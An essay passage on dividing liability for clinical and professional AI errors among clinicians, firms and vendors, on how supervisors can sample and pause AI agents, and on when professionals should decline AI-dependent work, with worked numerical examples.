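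### Dividing liability between professional, firm and vendor

Law360 reported that Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, complained that a federal rule would leave "solely the clinician" liable when an algorithm discriminated against a patient. Ehrenfeld thought responsibility should fall on whoever was best placed to reduce the harm. Economists have long made much the same argument about accidents.

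In an invented example, an AI tool has a fault that harms one patient in 1,000, and each case costs $50,000. Five hundred doctors use the tool on 200 patients each, so it harms 100 patients and causes $5 million of damage. The vendor could remove the fault for $500,000. A doctor could instead make an extra check, which costs $20 per patient and prevents half the harm.

If only the doctors are liable, each has good reason to make the check, which costs $4,000 and leaves an expected loss of $5,000. Together they bear $4.5 million, nine times what the vendor would have spent. In theory they could pay the vendor to fix the fault, but each has only $9,000 at stake and sees too few patients to notice it. If a doctor's 200 patients were a year's work, the doctor would expect to see one case every five years.

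If the vendor is liable, it has a reason to spend the $500,000. But vendor liability is not the right remedy for every error, because a vendor cannot know that a hospital gives its doctors 18 seconds for each case, or that a doctor ignored a blood test on the screen.

| Who is liable | Errors they can best prevent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The professional | Those that turn on facts about one patient or client | Cannot test the model, and may not control the tool or the workload |
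| The firm or hospital | Those caused by poor local testing, excessive permissions or too little time | Saves money by cutting supervision, and may lack technical staff |
| The vendor | Faults that affect every user | Cannot see local use, and may be unable to pay |

The AMA's liability brief of 29 October 2026 follows this logic. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, developers would be responsible for what they build, health systems for how they use it, and doctors for the clinical judgment they can meaningfully exercise. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's view that protecting patients requires every party to be accountable for its own part. The argument is sound, although the AMA represents doctors, who would benefit from sharing liability with richer defendants.

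Contracts can undo such a division. An indemnity clause may require a hospital to cover the vendor's losses, even if the software was at fault. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's brief targets these clauses. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation hosted by an insurer of nurses, advises buyers to negotiate for an indemnity from the vendor, adequate insurance and information for monitoring the tool. A large hospital group may get these terms, but a doctor in a small practice probably won't.

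Insurance has to reflect how many patients one fault can affect. In its August text, the Cicero Institute gives $1 million per incident and $3 million in total as an example of suitable cover, though it also tells companies to account for the number of patients they treat. In the invented example, $3 million would compensate only 60 of the 100 injured patients.

Dividing liability also makes it harder for those patients to recover damages, since they may face three defendants blaming one another. One solution is to let a patient recover the full amount from the hospital, which can then claim a share from the vendor. The hospital chose the vendor and has the contract, the logs and the lawyers. Audit already works roughly this way for clients, since the firm that signs the opinion cannot pass its responsibility to the maker of its software.

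### What the supervisor still does

A supervisor who no longer checks every case has to decide beforehand what the agent may do. An engineer might let an agent that controls a water network close most valves on its own for up to ten minutes, but never the one that supplies a hospital. Setting those limits requires knowledge of pipes and hospitals as well as software. The engineer also has to keep the agent's work within the range of tested conditions.

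Judging the test is a separate skill, and it doesn't require knowing how to build a language model. A vendor that advertises an agent as "99.9% accurate" may have tested it on 500 cases without finding an error. That result supports an upper limit of 0.6% on the error rate, not the 0.1% that the vendor's claim implies. The supervisor should be able to work this out, and to ask where the cases came from, who decided which answers were correct and which version of the model was tested.

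Once the agent is in use, the supervisor needs to know whether its performance is changing. Suppose the firm with 400 cases a day stops full review and checks a random 20 a day, or 400 a month. The agent normally gets 0.1% of cases wrong, and the supervisor decides to pause it if a month's sample contains two or more errors. At the normal error rate, this rule will cause a false alarm in about 6% of months. If the error rate rises to 1%, the rule will trigger a pause within a month about 91% of the time.

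The sample takes two hours a day instead of 40. But at a 1% error rate, the agent would make about 80 errors in the month before the pause, and the reviewers would see only about four of them. Sampling can detect a failing agent, but it does little for the clients whose cases nobody reviewed. It also depends on good reviewers, because if they recognise only a quarter of the errors in the sample, their chance of detecting the change within a month falls from 91% to about 26%.

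Stopping an agent can be difficult because it may be halfway through a task. If a lawyer stops one after it has sent seven of 20 letters, somebody has to find out which seven were sent and tell the recipients if the letters were wrong. A supervisor needs a record of completed actions, a way to undo those that can be undone, and enough people to take over the unfinished work. A hospital that has dismissed the staff who used to handle renewals may be unable to pause its agent for long, regardless of its policy.

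In its August 2026 framework on the physician's role, the AMA expects doctors to keep weighing risks and each patient's goals, and adds that this judgment requires suitable education (AMA). Setting sampling and stopping rules requires different education. Most doctors and lawyers have never had to decide how many cases to check or how many errors should trigger a pause.

### Declining the work

Sometimes a professional cannot do the work without an agent, but the evidence does not support relying on that agent. Existing rules cover work beyond a professional's competence. Under the ABA's Model Rules, a lawyer must decline a matter, or withdraw from it, if representing the client would breach the rules of conduct. The NSPE's code bars engineers from signing plans on subjects in which they lack competence.

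AI agents make these duties easier to evade because they let a professional produce work that looks competent. A family lawyer asked to structure a cross-border merger would once have had nothing to send the client, but can now send a polished 60-page plan. The plan may be right, but if the lawyer cannot judge it and has no relevant test results, the lawyer has no basis for the assurance the client is paying for.

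Instead of refusing the whole job, the lawyer could bring in a merger specialist, use the agent only for parts that someone can check, or tell the client plainly which conclusions nobody has verified. Auditors likewise have a formal way to tell readers of the accounts what they could not establish. If they cannot get enough evidence about part of the accounts, they must qualify their opinion. If the gap could be both material and pervasive, they must disclaim an opinion or, in some cases, withdraw.

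Disclosure has limits, since a patient who hears that nobody can verify a treatment plan may have no way to decide what to do. The case for declining is strongest when an error would be serious and irreversible, no relevant test exists, and a safer option is available. Without a safer option, refusing can also do harm. A patient with a rare disease and no specialist within reach might sensibly prefer an agent's untested advice to nothing, as long as the doctor does not present it as verified.

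Refusing also puts the professional at risk. A lawyer who turns down the merger may lose the client to a competitor who asks fewer questions, and an employed doctor who will not use the hospital's agent may lose the job. A duty to decline gives them a rule to cite when a client or manager objects. The duty works better if the regulator also disciplines competitors who accept such work and protects employees who refuse it.
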